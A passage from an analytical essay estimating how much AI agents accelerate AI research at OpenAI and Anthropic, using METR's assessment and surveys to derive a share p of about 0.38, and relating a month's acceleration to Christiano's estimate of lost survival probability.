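There was little to measure when Karnofsky's critic argued that AI would speed up AI research, but there was much more by late 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated the share of assigned research tasks that its agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, since the mix of tasks changed.

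Doing more tasks doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

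METR spent 11 weeks studying the effect on progress itself. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

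These figures give a rough value of p for AI assistance as a whole. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic has gained 0.9, and AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of that. The share of its speed that depends on AI is therefore

0.72 / 1.9 = 0.38.

If Anthropic had acquired equally useful research agents a month earlier, it would now be about 11 days further ahead. With a factor of 1.4, the gain is seven days, and METR's full range gives between two and 16 days. These estimates are for a company's whole set of agents. Getting a single new model a month early gains less, because it replaces an older one that was already helping.

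A survey at OpenAI points to a similar benefit. The Rundown AI reports that, in a hypothetical trade, the median of 101 respondents would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. METR's figures imply that AI assistance makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. But the respondents were valuing a tool they use every day, and labour is only one input to research.

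This assistance is too recent to have multiplied the effects of GPT-3, RLHF or ChatGPT in the years just after they appeared. OpenAI's September report says its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. A comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, was as useful as making everyone work about 1.3 times as fast. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. Even after Anthropic had built the more capable Mythos, Todd thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

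The earlier work could still matter if it brought forward the date when agents became useful. But as with Christiano's few days, a faster period later on can only preserve that head start or shrink it, depending on whether the field could have entered the faster period without the head start. The faster period is therefore no reason to raise p for work done between 2017 and 2022.

It does raise p for work done now, because a better research agent can help build the next model within weeks. A better language model in 2020 could do little for research except attract people and money. The benefit begins when a company's own staff get the model, so withholding the model from the public doesn't delay that benefit. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

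But a higher p may not mean a larger acceleration, because N is now so short. If a rival would have produced equally useful agents a month later, a p of 0.38 gives 11 days, and less if the rival already has agents almost as good. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort as AI does the rest, and computing power may become a tighter limit. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and p would rise if AI came to supply a larger share of the field's speed.

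### What a month is worth

Christiano guessed in 2022 that a year of acceleration lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, which is less than about one chance in 1,200 for each month. If GPT-3 sped others up by six months, then by that guess it lowered the chance of survival by less than one in 2,000 with a p of 0.1, and by less than one in 200 with a p of 1. One objection to treating these reductions as small is that acceleration also took away time in which the safety field could have grown. The field's growth didn't depend on interest in AI, so an extra month would have given it more people as well as more working time. If it grew by a quarter each year, the extra month would have made it about 2 percent larger when powerful AI arrived. Christiano made this point in the same discussion and thought the lost growth mattered more than the safety research lost at the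 time, so his guess may already allow for it.
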